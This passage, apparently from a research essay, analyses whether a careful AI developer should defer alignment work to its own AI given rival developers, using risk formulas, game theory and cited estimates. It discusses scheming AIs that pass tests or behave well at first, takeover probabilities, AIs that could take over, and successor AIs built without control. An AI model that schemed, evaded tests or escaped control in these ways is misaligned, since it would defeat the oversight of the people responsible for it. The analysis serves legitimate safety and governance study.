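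There is little direct evidence on whether different AI models share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. These results make it plausible that models also share blind spots in the kind of judgment a developer would hand over.

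However, the figure partly reflects the study's definition of error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two sound forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% will always have identical errors without sharing any flaw. Models that misjudge the same elections or court cases also don't necessarily share hidden goals, so the study provides little evidence about scheming.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explores which of a sample of alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions, and recommends that researchers examine shared failure whenever they assess a safety proposal. A developer deciding whether to defer could list the techniques that both it and its rival depend on, then the ones that only it uses, and identify which of them would have to fail for its handoff to end badly. If it can't do this, it should calculate the risk under both independent and shared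 failure and see whether its choice changes.

### Whether the first to build settles the matter

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here on his own behalf, gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%. If humanity survives, whichever country built it first shapes the world order, and you would prefer that country to be yours.

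Carlsmith says that if the other country is going to rush, you have a strong argument for rushing too, since being first lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a better outcome if humanity survives. This is the clearest form of the "better us than them" argument from rivals.

Comparing 50% with 60% works because whoever builds superintelligence first settles the outcome. In the formula, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.6, the rival is certain to rush and *k* is 1. If *k* is 0 instead, the other country builds its own superintelligence even if you succeed, and the total risk is 80% if the failures are independent. That is 20 points higher than if you refuse to rush. With these values of *a* and *b*, rushing is less risky than refusing only if *k*, the chance that your AI ends the danger from the other country, is above about two in three. Carlsmith notes that rushing may add to the risk from the other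 side's rushing if alignment failures on the two sides are not fully correlated, and that slowing down may then be the only rational choice for both.

His main point is that, with the same numbers, mutual restraint can be the better choice even if whichever country builds first determines the outcome. If the other country holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and a better place in the world order may well not be worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk. So the race can be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side has good reason to rush if the other rushes and to wait if the other waits.

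For a decision-maker who doesn't know what the other country will do, holding back carries a lower risk of extinction than rushing if there is more than a 20% chance that the other country will also hold back. The risk from holding back is 60% if the other country rushes and 10% if it waits. This averages 50%, the same as the risk from rushing, when the other country is 80% likely to rush.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the decision-maker cares about who wins. Suppose a decision-maker values survival under the other country's order half as much as survival under its own, and survival under a shared order three quarters as much. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that the other side will wait is at least about 63%. Two officials who agree on every probability could therefore disagree about the decision, and a company that defends a handoff as reducing risk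 should say how much of its case comes from wanting to win.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a related conclusion about states racing to build human-level AI. They accept that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and add that each side can influence what the other does. Carlsmith, however, allows for an actor that will rush whatever others do, for example because it doesn't believe the risk is real. Against such a rival, *q*₀ is close to 1, and the decision depends on the two failure risks and on *k*.

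*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about the first to build. In its economic model, several companies develop AI at the same time, and each adds to the total risk. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, and nothing one company achieves protects the others, so *k* is 0.

Gan's baseline assumes that three racing companies contribute equally to a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by AI Futures Project. If their failures are independent, each company has about a 37% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, and the chance that none of them does is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%. If one company dropped out and the other two carried on exactly as before, the total chance of catastrophe would fall to about 60%.

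In this example, a single company's withdrawal would cut the total risk by about 15 points, to 60%, which is still very dangerous. If companies' dangers add up in this way, each refusal removes some danger, and the remaining risk is no reason for the company to add its own share back. People who say that refusing is pointless because others will continue are often picturing a race like this, where refusing would still reduce the risk.

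### How much care changes the risk

The worked example assumes that a careful handoff is much safer than a careless one. One researcher's published estimates give a sense of how large the difference might be. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations with progressively less political will to deal with the danger:

- In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled development of AI.
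- In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years.
- In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety and then hands off quickly.
- In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power.
- In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his judgments, and other researchers would give different numbers. They are also estimates of the total risk in each kind of world, so a developer shouldn't enter them in the formula as the risk of its own or its rival's handoff.

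Plan A differs from Plan E mainly in time and cooperation, and a careful company acting alone can obtain little of either. At best it is in Plan C, so it can't assume Plan A's 7% risk. But the gap in risk between Plan A and Plan E is large enough to make even a small chance of cooperation valuable. If a refusal raised the chance of a Plan A world by ten percentage points at the expense of a Plan E world, it would cut the total risk by about seven points, the same reduction that deferring gave in the worked example when *k* was 0.5. Nobody has shown that one company's refusal could have such a large effect, but assuming without investigation that it has none is likely to tilt an assessment towards deferring.

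The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt co-wrote, covers a company in roughly the position of Plan C. Its leaders make sacrifices for safety, and it is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. According to the summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a takeover by misaligned AI is still "arguably the most likely outcome", and the company would sometimes go ahead despite substantial risk because the danger from outside it is greater. If takeover is that likely, the illustrative 20% for a careful handoff is optimistic.

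Greenblatt is much more hopeful about what happens after a handoff that starts well. In the Redwood Research essay he guesses, with a question mark, that AIs that start out aligned, wise and competent enough would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month of lead remaining. Those risks include both misaligned successors and dangers from outside, so his guess implies that *k* is around 0.9 or more.

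When *k* is high, the argument from rivals supports deferring even if the careful developer's own risk is much higher. With *k* at 0.9 and the other numbers as in the worked example, deferring carries a total risk of only 24%, and it beats refusing until the careful developer's own risk reaches about 42%. That helps explain how someone can describe a rushed handoff as hugely risky and still consider it the best option available. But the argument then depends almost entirely on whether the AI is trustworthy at the moment of the handoff. The 90% estimate applies only if it is, so a developer can't use that estimate to make up for doubts about scheming.

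### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares deferring now with refusing for good, but a developer with a lead can also defer later. Suppose that six more months of work would cut its own risk from 20% to 10%, but would use up some of the lead and so lower *k* from 0.5 to 0.4. The total risk is 38% if it defers now and about 34% if it waits. Waiting is better as long as *k* stays above about 0.31. Redwood Research expects this trade-off to be hard to judge, because developers probably won't know how much time their AI will need after the handoff. The *AI 2040* roadmap would have a company use most of its lead before the handoff and keep some for afterwards.

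*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and suggests that waiting could greatly reduce the risk. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader pauses alone for safety work at the best moment, and 6.7% if both pause for 24 months. These figures assume that the most dangerous stretch of development would take 18 months at full speed. If it would take 36 months, the chances rise to 87%, 49% and 26%.

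The leader in this model can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Recent leading AI models have kept first place for only about seven weeks, so a company should measure its actual lead before counting on a benefit of that size. Still, the result is a reason not to treat refusal as simply standing aside while a rival hands off, because a leader that refuses for now keeps the option of a safer handoff.

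The risk of a handoff can also change after it happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance. Both are exposed to disaster while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle, and the risk rises as that gap widens. In a model like this, *a* and *b* depend on choices that both companies make before and after the handoff, which a single number for each doesn't show.

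Timing also matters because a catastrophe this year rules out any later rescue, whereas a danger expected next year may never arrive. The rival might run into technical trouble, or a government might stop it. The developer should include these possibilities when it estimates whether the rival will hand off, but it will miss them if it bases the estimate on the rival's current plans. In the worked example, a one-in-four chance that something unforeseen stops the rival lowers the risk of refusing from 45% to about 34% and raises the break-even value of *k* from 0.31 to 0.49. It lowers the risk of deferring by less, because stopping the rival next year can't undo a handoff that has already gone wrong.

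The case for deferring is stronger when there are several rivals. If two rivals each have the 45% risk of the worked example, and their failures are independent, the total risk from refusing is about 70%. The careful developer's own 20% risk then adds less to the total, and its AI needs only about a 14% chance of neutralising each rival for deferring to be as safe as refusing. But several rivals are harder to neutralise than one. An agreement that satisfies one company may not satisfy the next, and an AI that has to slow down several projects at once is more likely to be too late for one of them.

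The danger can also return after a success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that risks from AI can arise at stages long after the first human-level system, even if that system is safe. They also list catastrophes that don't require misaligned AI, including war to prevent a competitor from gaining a decisive advantage and the use of obedient AI to seize power. A careful developer whose handoff works perfectly could still provoke an attack or give a few people enormous power. It should include these outcomes in *a* and count the rival as neutralised only if the danger does not return.

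Refusing may also delay the benefits of safe AI, which the formula leaves out. Carlsmith weighs such a delay against the risk of misalignment. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. His calculation assumes an ideal pause that everyone joins and that can end sensibly, and one company's refusal doesn't meet those conditions. But the differences in total risk between deferring and refusing in the worked example are seven and eleven percentage points, so counting a year's delay would change the choice only where the two risks are nearly equal.

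## How the careful developer's AI could reduce the danger from rivals

The best case for deferring is that the careful developer's AI could deal with the danger from rivals in time, while people working with supervised AI could not. Supervision is usually thought to be too slow. If a rival is three months from a dangerous handoff, a trusted AI might do decades of research and negotiation in those months, provided it never has to wait for anyone to check its work.

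The *AI 2040* alignment roadmap describes several ways the leading AI could reduce the danger from less careful rivals. It could work out how to align very capable systems and share the method with everyone. It could stay so far ahead that a rival's misaligned AI could do little harm. Or it could help win regulation or an agreement that holds every developer to safe methods. The roadmap also lists obstructing rivals' projects directly, which would probably be illegal and could start a conflict.

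### Giving rivals alignment methods that work

Redwood Research suggests that AIs could reduce the danger from other companies' systems by publishing and promoting alignment methods. This is the most attractive route because it doesn't require anyone to lose the race. The rival still hands alignment decisions to AI, but to a safe one. The rival has to adopt the method, though, and it has to work on both developers' models.

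A rival may refuse to use the alignment method if it is expensive. According to the roadmap, competitors would use a cheap solution, and the world would end up with many aligned AIs under different owners. Competitors who are racing hard would reject an expensive solution. Supporters of a handoff can reply that the AI would also work on making the method cheaper, and that no company wants its own AI to turn on it. This reply is strong for a rival that understands the danger and lacks a solution. It is much weaker for a rival that doesn't believe AIs will scheme, because that company sees no benefit that would justify the expense.

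The rival would also find it hard to trust alignment research done by the careful developer's AI. The careful developer deferred to its AI because people could not check this research. The rival's staff can't check it either, and it would come from a competitor. Some methods are easier to test than to invent, so the rival could plant misbehaviour in its own models and see whether the method removes it. But passing such a test would not show that the method works on a scheming AI that recognises tests.

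The time needed includes the time the rival takes to test and adopt a new method. Suppose the AI finds a method in two weeks, and the rival then takes a month to test it and two months to retrain its model. The method arrives in time only if the rival was more than three and a half months from its handoff when the AI started. The careful developer's AI can shorten the two-week search but has little control over the rest.

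Sharing alignment methods can also create new dangers. Redwood Research notes that poor alignment currently limits how useful AI is, so a method that fixes it could help careless developers move faster. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is also more useful to an owner with bad intentions. And since a developer can share methods without handing alignment decisions to AI, sharing is a reason to hand them over only if doing so would produce much better methods, or produce them much sooner.

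### Staying ahead of rivals

Being ahead helps only if the leader's AI can protect people from whatever a rival's AI does, because a lead does not stop the rival from handing alignment decisions to its AI. Redwood Research therefore counts more capable AI, physical industry and military strength as parts of staying ahead. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect the leader's AI to need active defences, for example against biological weapons. Where attacking is easier than defending, a small lead may not be enough.

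The leader also has to keep its own AI safe as it advances. Redwood Research uses the term "tax" for the effort that goes into keeping each generation of AI trustworthy and competent at safety work, relative to the effort that goes into making it more capable. The safety effort could be negligible or ten times the effort put into capabilities.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival that has the same resources and spends nothing on safety, and that progress is proportional to effort. If the leader's safety tax is 25%, meaning that safety takes a quarter as much effort as capabilities, it advances at 80% of the rival's pace, and the rival catches up after 15 months. With a tax of 100%, the rival catches up after six months. If safety takes ten times as much effort as capabilities, the rival catches up after a little over three months, barely later than if the leader had stopped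 advancing altogether.

Greenblatt expects safety to eventually require little extra time and effort, partly because abundant AI labour should help safety work more than capabilities work. The leader would then only have to get through the early period, when safety requires much more. If he is wrong, the leader must stay ahead for as long as anyone else could build something dangerous.

Staying ahead also concentrates power more than the other routes do. A company whose AI was far ahead in industry and military technology would have power that no voter gave it. An obedient AI would make this worse, because a few executives could use all of that power. Redwood Research leaves open which people the AI should obey. Monitoring the AI offers little protection, since the people who might abuse the AI could also switch off the monitoring.

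### Winning regulation or an agreement

The leader could try to persuade governments to restrict its competitors. The law could bar everyone else from building advanced AI, or it could let everyone continue but require them all to use safe methods, even expensive ones. The second option fixes the main weakness of sharing safe methods, because a company loses less by paying for safety if its competitors have to pay too.

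AI could do a good deal to help enforce such rules. It could design chips that report how their owners use them, or search for secret projects. It could also monitor a competitor's data centre and tell outsiders only whether the competitor is complying, which would protect commercial and military secrets. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the deal at the centre of *AI 2040* as one in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, where AI improves AI at an ever faster pace.

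*Types of Handoff to AIs* makes the bolder proposal that AIs enforce the agreement. The United States and China might both want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, but neither can trust the other's future leaders to keep the promise. They might be able to trust AIs trained to keep it. But each side would first need to know that the AIs are honest. If the careful developer can't verify that its own AI is honest, a foreign government has even less reason to believe it is.

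This route also depends most on how fast human institutions can act. Advisers that think fifty times faster would not speed up a legislature's debates by the same amount, and inspectors would still have to travel to data centres. If a rival is three months away, a new law would probably come too late unless governments had done most of the work before the handoff. An emergency order could be quicker, but it would need a government that already took the danger seriously.

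An AI that tries to speed things up by being very persuasive is itself dangerous. Redwood Research asks how much persuasive ability would be acceptable in an AI that lobbies a government, and whether the answer changes if a competitor's AI is already using superhuman persuasion. A developer should settle both questions before handing alignment decisions to AI, since an official who has been talking to such an AI may be unable to tell good advice from manipulation. If the AI recommends a law that bars all competitors, its owners would profit from the resulting monopoly.

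A handoff is less necessary on this route than on the others. According to the roadmap, people can check much of the verification work, for example by having one team try to defeat a monitoring system that another team has built. Supervised AI could therefore do a large part of it. A developer that plans to rely on an agreement should ask what it could have ready now rather than what its AI could achieve after a handoff.

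### The arithmetic of an early handoff

One reconstruction of Greenblatt's reasoning quantifies the claim that only unsupervised AI would be fast enough. In its scenario, a rival is three months from an intelligence explosion. To deal with this safely, the careful developer needs advances in machine learning, strategy and philosophy that would take people 25 to 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as the developer has.

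The AI is supposed to make up the difference in three ways. Each copy thinks about 50 times faster than a person. The company runs 100,000 copies where it might have had 1,000 researchers, which speeds up the work by another 10 to 20 times. The gain is less than a hundredfold because large groups duplicate work and wait for one another. The copies also work around the clock, which triples the speed again. Multiplied together, these guesses give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000 times, so the AI could finish in time even if some of the guesses are too high.

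In the same reconstruction, people who check the work with AI's help might manage a tenfold speedup with reasonable safety, but not a hundredfold one. The roadmap gives a lower estimate: safety research would speed up by only about three times on average during the period in which AI speeds up the labour of AI research by three to fifteen times. The table shows how much work each speedup would allow, measured in the time a human team would need.

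| Speedup of safety work | Work done in one month | Work done in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 100 times | about 8 years | 25 years |
| 500 times | about 42 years | 125 years |
| 1,500 times | 125 years | 375 years |

If the work would take people 25 years, supervised AI at ten times human speed would finish a tenth of it in three months. The case for an early handoff is strong if these numbers are roughly right, but they are all guesses, and some are much weaker than others.

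The size of the workload is the least certain estimate. Nobody has a list of the research that would take 25 to 125 years, so the true figure could be ten times smaller or larger. The figure also depends on what the AI must finish before the deadline. If it needs a complete solution for superintelligence, the figure may be too low. If it only needs to gain another six months, for example by helping to negotiate a pause, most of the research can wait, and supervised AI might do enough.

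A 50-fold speedup is plausible for thinking. Redwood Research uses that number when describing a large project after a handoff, with thousands to hundreds of thousands of AIs working for months. But it doesn't apply to all of the project's work. Although a handoff removes the delay from human checking, experiments still take time to run on a limited supply of chips, and outsiders still take time to reply. By Amdahl's law, if 1% of the work goes no faster than before, the whole project can't speed up more than 100 times. A 500-fold speedup requires that share to be below 0.2%.

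Extra copies help only with work that many researchers can do at once. At 50 times human speed, each copy gets 12.5 years of thinking time in three months. If the missing research is a chain of ideas that each depend on the last, and the chain takes 25 years of thinking, even 100,000 copies won't finish it in that time. The copies can try many approaches in parallel, which should help with some problems, but nobody knows how much of alignment research consists of such problems.

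The general claim that people are the bottleneck has better support. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, observe that limited time and resources restrict how well people can oversee AI. How much this slows safety research is disputed, and a developer can investigate that before it hands anything off. It could run some of its current safety projects with full human checks and others with light checks, then compare how long they took and how many serious errors an independent team found later. If full checks allow a thirtyfold speedup, three months of supervised work would cover seven and a half years of research, and the case for an early handoff would be considerably weaker.

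### What Greenblatt's one-month estimate assumes

Greenblatt guesses that a handoff with perhaps a month of lead left has a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. The speed of AI thinking helps explain this guess. In one month, an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person does about four years of thinking, and many copies work in parallel. In the Redwood Research essay, he and Stastny say the first catastrophic danger from outside may come substantially later than the handoff. The AI does not have to solve everything in the first month if it can keep gaining time, through agreements or policy advocacy, as fast as it uses it.

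The estimate assumes that the AIs are not scheming and that the initial AIs are aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more aligned and wiser, so that small early flaws shrink over time. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this can happen, but less sure how it works or how hard it is to get AIs good enough to start it.

In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he gives three requirements for handing off all decisions:

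- The AIs must be wise and competent on questions that are extremely hard to check, such as what a company's safety strategy should be.
- They must really be trying to do what people want on those questions.
- They must not be seeking power for themselves, or must be doing so only to a small degree.

He suspects that the first two may be harder to meet in practice than the third.

A developer that is unsure about these conditions has to multiply their probabilities. Suppose it is 80% confident that its AI is not scheming, and 70% confident that a non-scheming AI would be otherwise good enough. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. Most of the risk is that the AI is scheming or is not good enough in other ways.

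The month also doesn't include preparation. Redwood Research expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to make a handoff safe, so a developer would need a lead of perhaps four months in total. Recent models have typically held first place for seven weeks, less than half that time. Greenblatt and Stastny think testing an AI's judgment would probably be a "huge mess" if a company had to do it all in a few months, and much easier if it had a few years.

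Waiting too long to hand off can also increase the danger. If a company uses so much of its lead on preparation that its present AI no longer has time to deal with the rival, it may train a stronger model to do the work faster. Training uses up more of the lead, and the handoff becomes more dangerous because the stronger model is more likely to be scheming. The company could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of the lead to keep for the AI, and by agreeing not to hand off at all if too little is left.

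Finally, the company has to let the AI act. In a draft on handoffs, AI Futures Project predicts that powerful actors will trust AIs too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. For a time, the AIs could take over if they wanted to, but people would still keep them from solving urgent problems. A company in that position has accepted nearly all the danger of a handoff and gets little of the benefit.

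Executives might also order the AI to go as fast as possible. Redwood Research imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. A handoff under such leaders would do much less to protect anyone from rivals, however good the AI was.

### Whether the AI's judgment would be good enough

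Every route requires the AI to make good strategic decisions, which it may do badly even if it is excellent at coding. Companies can easily grade code, so they have a strong incentive to train AI to write it well. They have much less incentive to train good judgment on questions that may take years to settle. Redwood Research worries that AIs could do the equivalent of thirty years of work on a conceptual problem and make far less progress than people would in that time. If so, the speedups in the table overstate how much progress the AI would make.

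Greenblatt replies that the AI needs only the judgment of a good human expert. He names four people working on AI whose views differ enormously, and thinks AIs that reason about as well as any of them would probably be good enough. He thinks mistakes on difficult questions might make the project five times slower without greatly raising the risk, if the AIs had a moderate amount of time. A project with a 500-fold speedup would then still have a 100-fold speedup, the minimum required in the three-month example.

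He also points out that human researchers would make the same mistakes, so expert disagreement is not a reason to prefer people. That is a fair reply to someone who would leave alignment to human researchers, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and it doesn't apply to an AI whose judgment is clearly worse than an expert's. Running more copies of such an AI could not make up for its poor judgment, because nobody knows how to divide a strategic question into parts that a poor strategist can answer.

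Some supporters of handing off expect AIs to do better than people. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in an essay that AIs will probably be more virtuous than people, make better decisions, and be better at deciding quickly during an intelligence explosion. If this were true of the careful developer's AI, the objection would fail. But greater virtue and better decisions would support a handoff even if there were no rivals, so a developer with good evidence that its AI has these advantages doesn't need the argument from rivals. A prediction about what AIs will eventually be like doesn't provide that evidence.

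### Whether rescue could come another way

A failed handoff also ends any chance of a later rescue through government action, an agreement or the rival's own technical problems. Supporters of a handoff reply that hoping for such a rescue is not a plan. Greenblatt and Stastny think the alternatives, such as a pause of several decades or digital copies of human minds, would probably be harder to reach than a successful handoff. The supporters' reply is reasonable if a developer that refuses a handoff would only wait, but it could also use supervised AI to demonstrate the danger to governments, build monitoring technology and test alignment methods.

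Even a small chance that this supervised work succeeds can make refusing safer than deferring. In the earlier example, refusing carried a 45% risk, and deferring carried a 38% risk if the AI had a 50% chance of removing the danger from the rival. If supervised AI has a 20% chance of removing that danger, the risk of refusing falls to 36%. The developer should therefore ask how much more its AI could do about rivals after a handoff than before one.

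### The AI inherits the race

After the handoff, the AI has to decide whether to build a more capable successor. It may not be sure that the successor would be aligned, and a rival's AI may be close behind. The AI now faces the argument from rivals, that if it holds back, a less careful AI will build something worse. An AI that accepts this argument may build a successor it can't control, and the successor will soon face the same choice.

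The risk of misalignment accumulates with each successor the AI builds. Suppose it builds six in turn before the danger from rivals is over, and each has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned. The chance that at least one is misaligned is about 26%. To keep that chance below 10% while racing rivals, the AI would have to hold the risk from each successor below about 1.7%.

The AI might make a better decision than people would about whether to keep racing. People race partly because they disagree about whether the danger is real, and a more capable AI might settle that question. It could also do the equivalent of years of thinking before each step. If the rival's AI reached the same conclusion about the danger, the two AIs might agree to stop more easily than their owners could.

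But the AI would be under some of the same pressures. Companies select AIs that are productive, and an AI that believes its current alignment methods are good enough will produce more than one that keeps stopping to question them. A rival's AI that is scheming may not want an honest agreement. The careful developer's AI is supposed to obey people, so if executives order it to build the next system, it may do so even if it thinks it shouldn't. A developer that counts on the AI's restraint should decide before the handoff when the AI may refuse to build a successor, and who, if anyone, may overrule it.

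## Whether deferring leads rivals to defer sooner

The argument from rivals assumes that the careful developer's choice won't change its rivals' plans. Critics reply that handing alignment decisions to AI would help cause the race that the developer cites as its reason. This objection can hold even if the rival would eventually have handed off anyway, because a rival that hands off sooner has less time to prepare and leaves the careful developer's AI less time to deal with the danger.

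In the worked example, deferring carried a total risk of 38% and refusing 45%, assuming an even chance (*k* = 0.5) that the careful developer's AI would remove the danger from the rival in time. Suppose the rival reacts by bringing its own handoff forward, which raises its chance of catastrophe, *b*, from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers *k* to 0.3. Deferring then carries a risk of about 50%, which is worse than refusing. The fall in *k* alone would remove the advantage of deferring.

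A small change of dates would be enough to do this. If the rival needs three and a half months to receive, test and adopt an alignment method, the method arrives in time for a handoff five months away but not for one three months away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give a reason to expect *b* to rise. Faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and fierce competition draws people and AI labour away from that research.

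### How one handoff could hurry another

The most obvious pressure on rivals is the fear of being left behind. A company whose AI no longer waits for human checks may soon have much better products, and its rivals can foresee losing sales without knowing whether the handoff is safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices seemed to depend on how the game had started, what the opponent did and how much they feared falling behind. But these findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the comparison between risk levels that the researchers had planned in advance. Volunteers' choices in a game are also a poor guide to what a company's board would do.

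A handoff by a respected developer would also make the step look safe. Rival directors who had rejected a handoff as reckless would find that harder to argue once the company with the best safety record had gone ahead. Yet the first few months would give them almost no new evidence that it was safe, since a scheming AI could also behave well at first. They could also hand off without doing the checks the first developer did.

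Methods can spread too. A rival that learned how to divide research among thousands of AIs, and which of their judgments to trust, would need less time to prepare. But leaks also reduce the benefit of going first. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead by going faster, and in his model the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real leaks are late and incomplete, so the first company still gets a head start, and companies still have much of their incentive to hurry.

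Investors and governments may also push rivals to defer. An investor who sees one company double its pace will ask the others why they still pay for human oversight that slows their AI down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Such officials could press a hesitant company to match a rival's handoff, or remove rules that would have delayed it.

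### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

How strongly a rival reacts depends on what it wants. People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith says developers might be in this position because each expects its own AI to be safer than its competitor's and because each wants to win if there is no catastrophe. But his two-country example showed that waiting can be the better choice if the rival waits too, in which case the race is a stag hunt.

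Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the same view of a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, which they call a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. The table shows your payoff in each game, using their illustrative numbers for the stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in your payoff for handing off while the rival waits.

| Your choice | Stag hunt, rival waits | Stag hunt, rival hands off | Prisoner's dilemma, rival waits | Prisoner's dilemma, rival hands off |
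|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hand off | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, your expectations about the rival don't matter, because handing off is better for you whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on those expectations. With these numbers, waiting is better unless you think the rival is more than about 89% likely to hand off. If handing off while the rival waits were worth 8 instead of 2, that threshold would be about 67%.

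Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to illustrate their argument, so the table is not evidence that the real race has this form. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous. Other states might go to war to stop the leader, a system able to defeat armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the few people in charge of it could overturn their own democracy. Rational governments that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. The argument applies only partly to companies, since a company has less to fear from an invasion and more to gain from a few profitable years.

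Still, some heads of these companies have described preferences like those of a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so", and Amodei said that he would prefer it. These statements did not commit either man to pausing, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But if both men meant what they said, whether they race depends partly on whether they expect their rivals to, and a prediction that everyone will race could affect what they expect.

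Suppose two companies each think there is a 60% chance that the other will hand alignment decisions to AI, and each would stop waiting if its estimate reached 67%. For now, both wait. Then the head of one company tells investors that handoffs are inevitable. The other company takes this as a hint that its rival plans to hand off, raises its estimate to 70% and starts preparing. The first company notices the preparations, raises its own estimate to 90%, and hands off. Each company's prediction about the other now seems right, although neither intended to hand off at first.

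Predicting that a rival will defect can be self-fulfilling, as Carlsmith warns. This applies to the argument from rivals, because a company that publicly accepts the argument tells its competitors that it will hand off as soon as it expects them to, and they would be foolish to ignore this.

Carlsmith expects one kind of actor to race whatever others do, because it denies the danger. Such a rival is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, since it wouldn't prefer a world in which everyone slowed down. No promise from the careful developer will change what it does unless evidence convinces it that the danger is real.

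Suspecting that a rival will never stop can be almost as bad as facing one that won't. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each think the other might be a type that never stops, under conditions where each would stop at once if it knew the other would. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The careful developer's handoff could therefore do harm simply by persuading a rational rival that the developer will never stop.

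### Leads, information and cheaper safety

A successful handoff would lengthen the careful developer's lead, and formal models disagree about whether a longer lead makes a race less risky. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing.

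If two teams know each other's skill and the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead. That is then its chance of a safe win. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − enmity), counting a safe win as 1. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than the lead divided by enmity, so the leader can be that safe and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose 0.4. With the same enmity and a lead of 0.5, it can choose full safety.

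In this model, a larger lead lets the careful developer take more care. But the race ends when the first AI arrives, so the model leaves out the danger from a follower that keeps developing its own AI.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait or gamble by deploying a version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both. The follower waits if the states are only moderately hostile or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. A hostile follower that is close behind cuts corners, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. On this account, a handoff would be dangerous if it left a hostile competitor slightly behind. If the handoff left the same competitor hopelessly behind,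 the competitor might give up, although Katzke and Futerman think it might attack the leader's data centres instead.

The models also seem to contradict each other about whether it is safer for rivals to know more about one another. *Racing to the precipice* finds that this knowledge increases the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little recklessness could win. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms which see each other's decisions immediately will stop once the risk of going further outweighs the profit. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, they can end up racing forever.

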